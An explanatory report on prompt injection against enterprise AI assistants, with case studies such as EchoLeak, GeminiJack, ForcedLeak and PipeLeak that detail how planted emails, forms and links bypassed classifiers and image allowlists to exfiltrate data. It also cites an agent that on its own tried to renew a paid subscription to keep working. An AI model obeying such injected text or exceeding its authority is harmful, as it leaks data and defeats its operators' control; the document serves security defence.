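# Prompt injection and exposed model endpoints as routes into company systems

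## Why outside access changes the risk

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions into the text that a large language model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the people who run the system. If the model only answers questions, the usual result is a false or embarrassing answer. But companies now connect models to email, customer records and software that acts on other systems, and in those cases a successful injection can reach whatever the model can reach. An attacker can also bypass the model and attack the servers and network addresses around it, which may hold the same data or the passwords to it.

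A model endpoint is a network address where software can send requests to a model or to the application built around it. When a customer types into a chat window on a company's website, the page passes each message to an endpoint in the background, but a program can also send messages to that endpoint directly. A public endpoint is one the company intends outsiders to reach, with or without a login. An open endpoint answers anyone because authentication, the check on who is calling, is missing or does not work.

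### How a model gets at company data

A hypothetical manufacturer buys parts from two hundred suppliers, who keep asking whether an order has gone through, when an invoice is due, and which version of a drawing to use. To answer them, the manufacturer builds an assistant around a language model and puts it behind an API, an interface through which programs send each other requests. Suppliers no longer need a person to send these questions, and many run an agent, which is a model that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, such as those for searching records or sending email. An agent that sends requests to another company's model or agent is a calling agent.

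The model learned nothing about this manufacturer's orders in training, so the application has to supply the facts when someone asks a question. Retrieval does this by adding documents that match the request to the model's input. When a supplier asks about a bracket, ordinary search software finds the bracket drawings and the correspondence about them, and the model receives both with the question.

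Tools let the model do more than read search results. The application describes each available operation to the model. To use one, the model produces text in a fixed format that names the operation and its input values. Ordinary software then carries out the operation and adds the result to the model's input. A connector is software that lets a model read from or act in another system, using credentials the connector holds. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data sources.

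Those credentials decide what the assistant can do. The permissions that a model or agent uses on behalf of a user or company are its delegated authority. In the simplest build of the supplier assistant, these permissions belong to a single account that can read every supplier's orders, because the assistant has to serve all the suppliers. Each supplier is entitled to see only its own orders, but every query reaches the database under the same account, so the database's permission check cannot stop one supplier from seeing another's prices. Developers can prevent this with a filter in ordinary code. If they rely on an instruction to the model instead, the suppliers' data stays separate only as long as the model follows that instruction.

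OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security managers, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there. In the guide's example, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for the renewal so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing a contract is a legal commitment that nobody asked it to make. An attacker exploits the same gap between what an agent can do and what someone has approved.

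### Instructions and data in one sequence

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, set out formally how an ordinary agent builds up its input. The input, or context, starts with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the descriptions of the tools and the user's request. In each round the model either stops or calls a tool, and the application appends the new turn, with whatever the tool returned, to what was there before:

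c_k = c_(k−1) ⊕ τ_k

Here c_k is the context after round k, τ_k is the agent's trace (its decisions, tool calls and their results) and ⊕ means "append". Nothing is removed from the context, so a sentence that arrives in the first tool result is still there at the fourth decision, and the model processes it again at each decision. Wen and colleagues saw this effect when they tested an agent without defences on four-round tasks. Instructions planted in the first round achieved the attacker's goal in about 61% of attempts, compared with about 15% for those planted in the second.

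All this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the short fragments into which software cuts text. Markers label each stretch as the operator's instructions, the user's request or a tool's output, and these labels ought to carry different authority. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style of the text more than its label. Earlier, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported tests of nine leading models of the time, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's part of the input did not reliably separate them either.

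Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page, such as the surname box, and the database executes it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. But developers can stop SQL injection by writing the command in advance with blanks in it, so that the database treats whatever fills a blank as a value and never as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models give developers no way to enforce such a rule. A model computes a likely next token from all the tokens so far, and that computation does not separate instructions from data. He concludes that nobody may ever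 fully remove the weakness, though he accepts that several techniques make an attack less likely to work. His argument is based on how the models operate and is not a proof.

In direct prompt injection, the requester sends the model instructions meant to override the operator's. For example, a supplier might ask a routine question and falsely add that it is calling on behalf of the manufacturer's auditors and needs everyone's prices. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing material that its maker forbids. He finds that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection because they think a rude or dangerous answer embarrasses the model's maker but does the developers no harm.

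Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the endpoint. The attacker plants instructions in content, such as an email or web page, that the model later reads while doing someone else's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text on a page for a search to fetch, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text, for instance by emailing an assistant that processes incoming mail. On Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, they showed that a web page could steer the model with text hidden from the person viewing it. The service blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but not when they arrived inside a page. They also built a mock email assistant that could read messages, look up the address book and send mail. A planted message led it to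 forward that same message to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads.

The models in those 2023 tests are long out of date, but the arrangement the tests exposed is still normal. It explains why Wen and colleagues expect indirect injection to do more harm than direct injection. The person whose request triggers the attack is innocent and may notice nothing, and an attacker can put the same text on many pages to reach many agents. The effect can also be delayed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document read in one session can corrupt an agent's stored memory and alter its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. A filter that inspects a single request and its answer is unlikely to connect the document to the later behaviour.

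### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their permissions on behalf of strangers long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard account, which takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.) Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

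The customer had no right to touch that file and never touched it directly. Hardy could not find a faulty line of code either. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that had licensed it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them.

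The supplier assistant is in the compiler's position. It acts for both the manufacturer, whose account can open every record, and the calling supplier, who has a right to only a few. Hardy's solution was to have the customer pass a reference that both identified the file and carried permission to write to it, so that the compiler never accidentally used its own authority for a customer. That works because a compiler handles file names in places that a programmer can find and change. A model, however, composes each tool call from everything in its context, and no line of code marks which sentence prompted the call. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can use the model's tools directly. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should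 drop to that party's. An assistant that opens a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's permissions while the email is in its context. The simplest version of the supplier assistant breaks this rule with every message it receives, because it keeps the manufacturer's access while it processes the supplier's text.

### Three conditions for data theft

A successful injection does not always lead to data theft. Willison names three conditions that together make theft possible: the model has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker can influence), and it has an exfiltration channel, which is any means of sending data out, such as a link, an image request, an email or a tool call. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to give the model instructions, or no way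 to get the data out.

Of the three conditions, companies most easily overlook the channel for sending data out, because using it need not look like sending anything. Suppose an assistant's chat window displays images from the web. If the model writes an image address containing a customer's name and order total, the window requests the image without anyone clicking, and the owner of the server at that address can read both details in the server's log. Willison considers the number of such channels almost unlimited, but later judged the channel to be generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove (Willison, 2025).

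Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adopts these conditions with one change. Its third property covers an agent that can either communicate externally or "change state", which means altering something in a system, such as a record, a setting or a payment. This addition matters for companies because an assistant that cannot send data out could still replace a supplier's bank details with an attacker's, and the next payment run would pay the attacker. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three properties in any one session.

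### Four versions of the supplier assistant

The manufacturer could have built its assistant in several ways, and what a hostile outsider stands to gain differs sharply between them.

| Set-up | Private data | Untrusted content | Exfiltration channel | What a hostile outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internal data, no outside access | Only what staff type in | Only what staff paste in | Possibly a link or image | Very little |
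| Outside access only | None | Every request | The reply | Odd answers, the operator's instructions, use of the model at the company's expense |
| Internal data only | Yes | Yes, if the model reads outside email or documents | Possibly a link or image | False answers to staff, and records if a channel exists |
| Internal data, outside access and email | Yes | Every request and every incoming message | The reply and email | Other suppliers' records, and messages in the company's name |

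Without internal data or outside access, the assistant only helps purchasing staff tidy up letters. An outsider's best option is to get an employee to paste in text from a hostile website, a trick that Greshake and colleagues describe. The model might then write a bad letter, but it has no records to search, so at most the employee's own conversation could leak.

If suppliers can use an assistant that has no access to company records, direct prompt injection is easy but nearly worthless. The assistant answers from the published catalogue and the ordering rules. An attacker can make it produce nonsense, extract the system prompt or run up the computing bill. Meta considers an injection to have no meaningful impact on an agent that is open to anyone but has no sensitive data. That holds only while the system prompt contains nothing secret. If a developer pastes a password or a discount table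 into it, the assistant has private data even without a connection to company records.

Owners are most likely to misjudge the risk of the version that has only internal data. Only purchasing staff can query the assistant, and its endpoint sits behind the company's login, but suppliers wrote most of what is in the department's files, including quotes, invoices, data sheets and complaints. Anyone who knows the department's email address can add to them. For example, a hostile supplier emails a plausible quote for brackets that contains extra instructions, perhaps hidden from the recipient. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, notes that injected text works whether or not it is visible, as long as the model processes it. Three weeks later, a buyer asks the assistant to compare bracket prices, and retrieval fetches the email because it is about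 bracket prices. The model then receives the planted instructions in the same sequence of tokens as the buyer's question, and it can search every contract the company has.

If the buyer's chat window loads images from outside addresses, the rival suppliers' prices can leave in an image request while the buyer reads the comparison. If the company has closed every such path, the theft fails, but the instructions can still manipulate the answer so that the hostile supplier's quote looks best. Meta concedes that its rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's answers, which it counts among the less serious results of an injection. It might be more serious for a purchasing department that signs a two-year contract based on such an answer. The exposure comes from who wrote the text that the model reads to answer questions, while "internal data only" describes who may ask them.

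In the last version, the assistant has the company's records, takes requests from suppliers' agents and can send email. Even without email, all three conditions hold, because the supplier's request is untrusted content, the records are private, and the reply goes to the outsider who asked. A dishonest supplier with a valid login can ask for a competitor's prices directly, without hidden text or image tricks, and reword the request if it fails.

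Email expands the set of possible attackers from two hundred suppliers to anyone who can get a message to the assistant. A stranger's message can instruct it to collect records and send them to an outside address, without any employee or supplier taking part. It can also make the assistant email the other suppliers from the manufacturer's real address to announce new delivery terms or ask for a login, and they would have good reason to trust the request. OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its maximum completed effect, the most consequential thing it can do before another person or system has to make an independent decision. The drafting aid can at most produce a paragraph that an employee will read before using, whereas an assistant that sends its own mail can send a message before anyone reviews it.

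### Three routes

Willison's conditions describe theft that goes through the model, but an intruder who can log in to the supplier assistant's database doesn't need the model. OpenAI's guide likewise lists prompt injection, the abuse of identity and delegation, and supply-chain compromise as separate things to test for. Connecting a model gives outsiders three routes into a company's systems. The route through content starts when an outsider plants instructions in an email, form, web page or document, which the model then reads while doing someone else's task. The route through callers involves an outsider, or an outsider's agent, sending requests to the model endpoint and getting more trust, or more of the company's authority, than it should. The route around the model involves an intruder getting in through a server, a faulty interface or a stolen credential and taking what the model could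 reach.

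## EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product, closely resembles the version of the supplier assistant that has only internal data. It answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. Only employees can query it, but anyone can email them. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot send company data to that stranger. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

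*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. The article also promotes software Aim developed to detect such attacks, so its broader claims about novelty and danger deserve some caution. The flaw itself is not in doubt, because Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the problem.

### From the inbox to the model

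When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the service that gives software access to a company's Microsoft 365 data. The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Copilot then adds the matching passages to the input of the model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Ravia. An attacker's email therefore had to get past Microsoft's filter and then match a question the employee would later ask.

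The filter was a classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them away from the model. The researchers got past it by wording the email as though its instructions were for its recipient, and by never mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI. A classifier learns from examples, and Ravia says that good collections of real injections are scarce, while an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language. Colleagues and customers also email each other instructions all day, so a filter cannot block every message that tells its reader to do something.

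Next, retrieval had to select the email. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. They then fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Ravia did not know whether Copilot worked this way. If it did, an email about one subject would match only questions about that subject, so the attacker would have to guess what the employee would ask. Matching by relevance keeps most stray emails out of most answers, though it is not a security measure.

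Aim Labs overcame this by writing one email to match many likely queries. Ravia calls the technique "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering questions from fetched documents. An attacker can send many emails or, as Aim Labs did, one very long email that the retrieval software cuts into chunks, each with its own embedding.

They first considered scattering the chunks with small misspellings, such as a digit in place of a letter. A model can still understand the misspelled text, but its embedding shifts. When they tried this with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means identical. That was lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could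 not work out which misspellings would spread the chunks evenly. They chose a simpler method and made the email look like a collection of staff guides. One section was presented as covering the onboarding of new employees, another common HR questions and another leave of absence, and each contained the same instructions.

In the demonstration, Copilot fetched the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often this would have worked in a real company. The label "zero-click", which security researchers use for attacks that need no action from the victim, applies only loosely, because the employee had to ask Copilot about something the email appeared to cover. But companies buy Copilot to answer such questions, so they could hardly have trained their staff to avoid the attack.

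### What Aim Labs meant by "LLM scope violation"

At this point the model's input contained the employee's question, the internal files that matched it and a piece of the attacker's email. In that piece, the attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and put it in a web address. Ravia describes no separate safeguard at this step. Microsoft relied on the classifier to keep injections away from the model, and the classifier had missed this one. The attack could now fail only if the model ignored the instructions, but the model followed them.

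Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". He uses the term for attacks in which instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In his view, an email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use internal company data.

Ravia wants this narrower term because "prompt injection" covers too many different things for anyone to build a precise defence against it. He compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows in the stack, one region of memory, and that helped them develop a specific protection. Ravia argues that a detector could similarly look for outside text that refers to inside data, even when the text doesn't look malicious.

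It is less clear how well such a detector could work, because the definition depends on what the user has consented to. Suppose a supplier writes "please check this invoice against our contract", and a buyer asks Copilot to deal with the email. This email also makes the model consult internal data, but the buyer wants it to. A detector would have to distinguish that case from EchoLeak, where nobody in the company had asked Copilot to put anything into an outside address. Ravia says Aim Labs has built a detector for scope violations, but gives no figures on how many attacks it catches or how much legitimate work it interrupts.

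The attacker could steal only what was already in the model's input. This included the conversation so far, the files Copilot had fetched and details it loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation, but not the whole mailbox. If an employee asked about parental leave, the attacker might get HR documents and anything else that had come up in the same conversation. The attacker could influence which subjects were exposed only by choosing the headings in the email.

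### How the data left

Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat page converts into formatted text, links and images. The researchers first planned to make the answer include a link to their own server, with the stolen data at the end of the address so that the server would log it. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers, but Markdown allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. The researchers had the model use one of those, and the link stayed in the answer.

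A link still needed a click, so the researchers switched to an image, which loads without one. The filter had the same gap for image addresses. But the Copilot page had a Content Security Policy that let the browser load images only from listed sites, and the researchers' server was not one of them.

They therefore looked for a site on the list that would forward a request to another server. Most of the listed sites belonged to Microsoft. One SharePoint service could forward requests, but only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to a site the attacker controlled. A Teams service would fetch content from an outside address for the browser without any invitation. The employee's browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server then contacted the attacker's server, with the data in the address.

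Copilot also normally names the documents behind an answer, which could have exposed the attack by leading the employee to the odd email. The researchers had written in the email that its recipient must never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it named.

Engineers can fix a link filter that misses some notations, or a relay that accepts any address, once they know about the problem. The classifier is harder to fix because an attacker can always reword the email and try again.

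### Why the permission checks passed

Copilot works with the permissions of the employee using it, and EchoLeak needed no others. The employee was allowed to read the internal files and had received the email in the normal way. Copilot was allowed to fetch both, and the browser was allowed to load an image from Teams. Each of these checks gave the right result, but they covered only whether a user could open a file or a page could load content from a website. They did not cover who had written the sentence that made Copilot copy the data into a web address.

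Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions instead of those of the person who starts it. Such a program can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, by misusing its permissions on behalf of a less privileged user. In EchoLeak, an email took the place of that user.

*EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), describes the result as "full privilege escalation across LLM trust boundaries". The phrase is accurate for the sender of the email, who gained the use of an employee's access. It could mislead an administrator, though, because Copilot never exceeded its permissions and a review of them would have found nothing wrong. Tighter permissions would have reduced what each employee could expose but would not have stopped the leak. Reddy and Gujral propose, among other remedies, access rules that take account of where text came from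 and stricter limits on the sites that the page can contact.

### The record

Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, according to Information Security Buzz. The details became public on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, although Ravia's article is dated 31 May. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

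No one is known to have used EchoLeak maliciously. Ravia writes that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. He also believes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. If so, customers depended entirely on Microsoft to fix the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral, researchers at George Washington University, published their analysis in November 2025, months after the fix. They did not discover EchoLeak, though some summaries credit them with it. In their subtitle, they call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the target was a commercial product in everyday use, not that criminals exploited it.

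Willison (2025) treats EchoLeak as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products, in which planted instructions make a model put private data into the address of a link. The attack also met his three conditions for data theft. Ravia claims EchoLeak was a first only in a narrower sense. He says that earlier demonstrations either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or could take only very restricted data, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation.

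### GeminiJack: planted text that runs its own searches

In December 2025 the security firm Noma Security published a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. The instructions could arrive in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared Google document. In Noma's example, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, an attacker shares a document about budgets with an employee, who gets no notification. When the employee later asks Gemini about budgets, Gemini retrieves the document.

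GeminiJack let the attacker reach much more than EchoLeak did. Aim Labs' email took what the employee's question had already brought into the model's input, but the text in GeminiJack told Gemini to also search the company's mail, calendars and documents. The attacker could choose the search terms, such as "confidential" or "salary", so a question about budgets could lead to the theft of pay records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that a company chooses in advance which sources the system can search, and the system then keeps that access for every query.

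The attack sent the results out in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. The employee still received the information they had asked for, according to SecurityWeek.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the flaw accurately and that it had been dealt with. The outlets disagree on whether Noma reported it in May or June 2025. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google fixed the flaw in November without disclosing the technical details. In one visible change, Google separated Vertex AI Search, the search product involved, from Gemini Enterprise. Neither SecurityWeek nor SC Media reports any attack on a real company.

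### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

A year after EchoLeak became public, researchers again got data out of Copilot through an image. In *SearchLeak* (2026), the security firm Varonis describes its own discovery of an attack that used the enterprise search page in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker put instructions into a link to Microsoft's genuine website and sent it to an employee, rather than relying on retrieval to deliver them. When the employee clicked the link, the search page took the instructions from the address and Copilot carried them out as though the employee had typed them.

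This falls somewhere between direct and indirect prompt injection, since an outsider wrote the instructions but they reached the model as the user's own request. A filter that checks only emails and documents for planted text would miss it. The attack requires a click, which EchoLeak did not, but the attacker does not have to wait for a suitable question and can decide what Copilot looks for. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and put its subject line into an image address. Even a subject line can be sensitive, because some contain login codes. Varonis says the attack could also reach calendars, SharePoint documents and other files open to the employee.

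Microsoft had a safeguard that turned the code for images in Copilot's answers into harmless plain text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot produced it, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran.

The list of permitted image sites was also still in place, and this time the way around it was through Bing. Bing lets people search with a picture, and its servers fetch the picture from whatever address they receive. Ravia's 2025 article had printed the list, which already included Bing. In both cases, a permitted site that fetches outside addresses could carry data to a site that was not permitted, and closing the Teams relay could not remove that weakness. Varonis advises companies to check their own lists for sites that do this.

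Microsoft patched the flaw, listed as CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reported lower numerical scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Varonis does not say whether anyone had used the flaw.

### Atlassian Rovo: a leak without a link or image

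Rovo is an assistant from the software company Atlassian that works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. The security firm PromptArmor disclosed a flaw in Rovo on 5 August 2026. Its *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* gives an example in which an employee uploads a file that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the end of an attacker's web address and opens that address with its own tool for retrieving pages.

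Rovo makes the request itself, so the attack does not need a link or an image in the answer, and filtering what the chat window displays would not prevent the leak. An employee who returned to the conversation later would see only the suggested ticket changes. PromptArmor found that the attack also worked when an organisation had switched off web search for Rovo, because the setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening pages. PromptArmor blames the lack of any protection against Rovo opening an address it has composed itself. Rovo also displays images from the web, which PromptArmor says could be another way to leak data, though it did not demonstrate a full attack using them.

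PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News (2026) questions the label because the victim has to give Rovo the file and then make a request. PromptArmor says the instructions could also come from a support ticket or a connected service, without an upload, although its published example does not show this.

This flaw has no confirmed fix. PromptArmor reported it to Atlassian on 23 May, received a case number two days later, followed up in June and July, and published after hearing nothing more. The Hacker News found no update by 8 August, and no fix appears to have been announced since. The finding also depends on PromptArmor's account alone, because nobody is known to have reproduced it independently and Atlassian does not appear to have commented publicly.

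Reports that Atlassian has fixed Rovo refer to a separate flaw, which Varonis discovered and describes in *RovoBlast*. As with SearchLeak, a link carried the instructions and the employee had to click on it. The researcher who reported the flaw used it to extract a private API key, a credential for software, from Confluence. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July 2026, but neither firm says whether the change affected instructions in uploaded files. Neither reports any use against a real organisation. For the unresolved flaw, The Hacker News suggests that companies restrict which apps and groups can use Rovo, reduce what its connectors can reach, and not rely on the web search setting alone.

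## ForcedLeak: a public web form and Salesforce records

Companies publish web forms for strangers to fill in, so an attacker who uses one doesn't have to choose an employee to target, as they would with an email, a shared file or a link. In July 2025 the security firm Noma Security found that text typed into such a form could make an AI agent send out a company's customer data. The flaw, which Noma named ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, a platform from the software company Salesforce for building sales, marketing and customer service agents.

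Salesforce is best known for customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps a database of a company's customers, prospective customers and dealings with both. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on a public page and turns whatever a visitor enters into a lead, the record of a prospective customer. Companies use these forms at conferences and in marketing campaigns, as Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025) explains. The visitor doesn't have to log in, and the text is stored alongside records that the company's own staff wrote.

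### From the form to the agent

The researchers set up their own form and looked for a field with room for instructions. They judged the name, company and email fields too short, at 40 or 80 characters each, but the Description field accepts 42,000. Their final text was only about 400 characters long, so a much lower limit would not have stopped them. Checking what people write in that field is also hard, because genuine enquiries are full of questions and requests.

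Noma wrote the planted text as a list of questions from a prospective customer. The list asked for the number of leads the company had and their email addresses, and told the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses. It also included a harmless general-knowledge question, which the researchers had already tried on the agent to see whether it would answer something unrelated to Salesforce. The agent answered, and Noma took this as a sign that its limits were too loose. This is weak evidence, because an agent confined to sales topics might still have answered the questions about leads.

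The submitted text stayed in the database and had no effect until an employee asked the agent about that lead. In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to check the lead, respond to the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent fetched the record and worked through the list. To answer the question about email addresses, it searched the other leads, which it could access for its normal work. The agent was therefore using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who had none, as Hardy's compiler did.

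The wording of the employee's request probably helped the attack. The request, which Noma calls the "final optimized prompt", told the agent to answer the lead's questions, which gave the agent a reason to treat the text in the record as tasks to carry out. Noma gives no success rate and no results for other requests, such as one for a summary of the lead. But the request was plausible, because a sales team might well ask an agent to answer a prospective customer's questions.

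EchoLeak's email had to resemble something an employee would later ask about. A planted lead is more likely to be read, because sales staff routinely go through new leads. The attack is also harder to investigate, because weeks may pass between the form submission and the theft, and the person who triggers the theft has made an ordinary request. A software update does not delete the planted text, so Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries.

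Andy Bennett, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, compares indirect prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. In one version, an attacker leaves code in a comment on a web page, and the code runs in the browser of each person who later opens the page. In ForcedLeak, the attacker's planted instructions also took effect later, when the agent processed them.

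### The five-dollar domain

The data left in an image request, as it did in EchoLeak. Salesforce, like Microsoft, had a list of sites from which the browser could load images, but one domain on the list had expired, so anyone could register it. Noma bought it for five dollars and used it for a server that recorded the email addresses. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says the attack had a good chance of going unnoticed because the data went to a domain that Salesforce trusted.

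Noma says the theft would have been impossible without this step, but an attacker might have managed without the expired domain. The list Noma published also allowed images from any address under an Amazon cloud domain, where anyone can rent space. Noma does not describe trying this route. In its advice on configuring Salesforce, PromptArmor warns administrators against entries that admit every site on a service where outsiders can publish.

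A permitted-address list limits which domain names the software can contact, but it doesn't verify who owns them now. The expired domain may have been safe when someone added it, but it became dangerous later without any change to the list. The list also doesn't control what a permitted site does with a request, which is why Bing could pass on data from Copilot in SearchLeak. And it covers only the traffic that the software checks against it. If an agent can also send email, even a perfect list of image sites won't prevent it from sending data out that way.

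### What Salesforce changed

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce took back the expired domain. It began enforcing Trusted URLs for Agentforce and its Einstein AI services on 8 September, according to *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025). This control requires an administrator to approve in advance any external address that an agent generates or calls, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Customers therefore have to maintain their own list of approved domains, which can also expire.

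Noma published its findings on 25 September. It first rated the severity at 9.1 out of 10 and later at 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce confirmed that it had received the report and released patches, and none of the published accounts mentions an attack on a real company. Noma, which sells security for AI agents, also warned that attackers could alter customer records, keep their access and move into connected systems, but its test took only the email addresses of leads.

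The fix restricted where agents could send data but did not address the instructions planted in a lead. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described Trusted URLs as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce also told the press that the patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". It did not claim that an agent would now ignore such instructions.

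Willison (2025), in a post on *ForcedLeak*, called the flaw a "classic lethal trifecta" bug, after his three conditions for data theft. There is a good argument for first blocking the routes by which data can leave, because ordinary code can block an address every time. But Salesforce had to block every route, since an attacker could use any it missed.

### The same form in 2026

In April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, disclosed a flaw in Agentforce that it called PipeLeak. As in ForcedLeak, the attacker planted text in a public lead form, and an employee triggered it by asking the agent to review the lead. This time the agent sent the data out by email, with a tool it was authorised to use. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Trusted URLs had no effect on email.

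PipeLeak could also take records in bulk. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that his team found no limit on how much the agent would send. The employee saw no sign that any data had been sent.

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the data exfiltration "configuration-specific". By this, Salesforce meant that customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Paz replied that an agent whose every operation needs approval is no longer an agent. Capsule sells software that checks agents' actions automatically, so it has an interest in that argument. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required confirmation by default for actions involving email.

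That default is narrower than the arrangement Paz objected to, because the agent can still search and summarise without asking anyone. It should stop an agent from silently emailing the database to a stranger. How well it works depends on whether the approver reads the recipient's address and the contents, which is less likely with dozens of emails to approve in a day.

The security firm Zenity published the third finding, which it called SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026, a day short of a year after Noma's publication. It too began with text in a Web-to-Lead form, and it got past Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find a website's numerical address from its name. A lookup normally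 ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner. If the name being looked up contains a customer's name and the size of a deal, the owner can read both from the lookup, even if no page or image loads.

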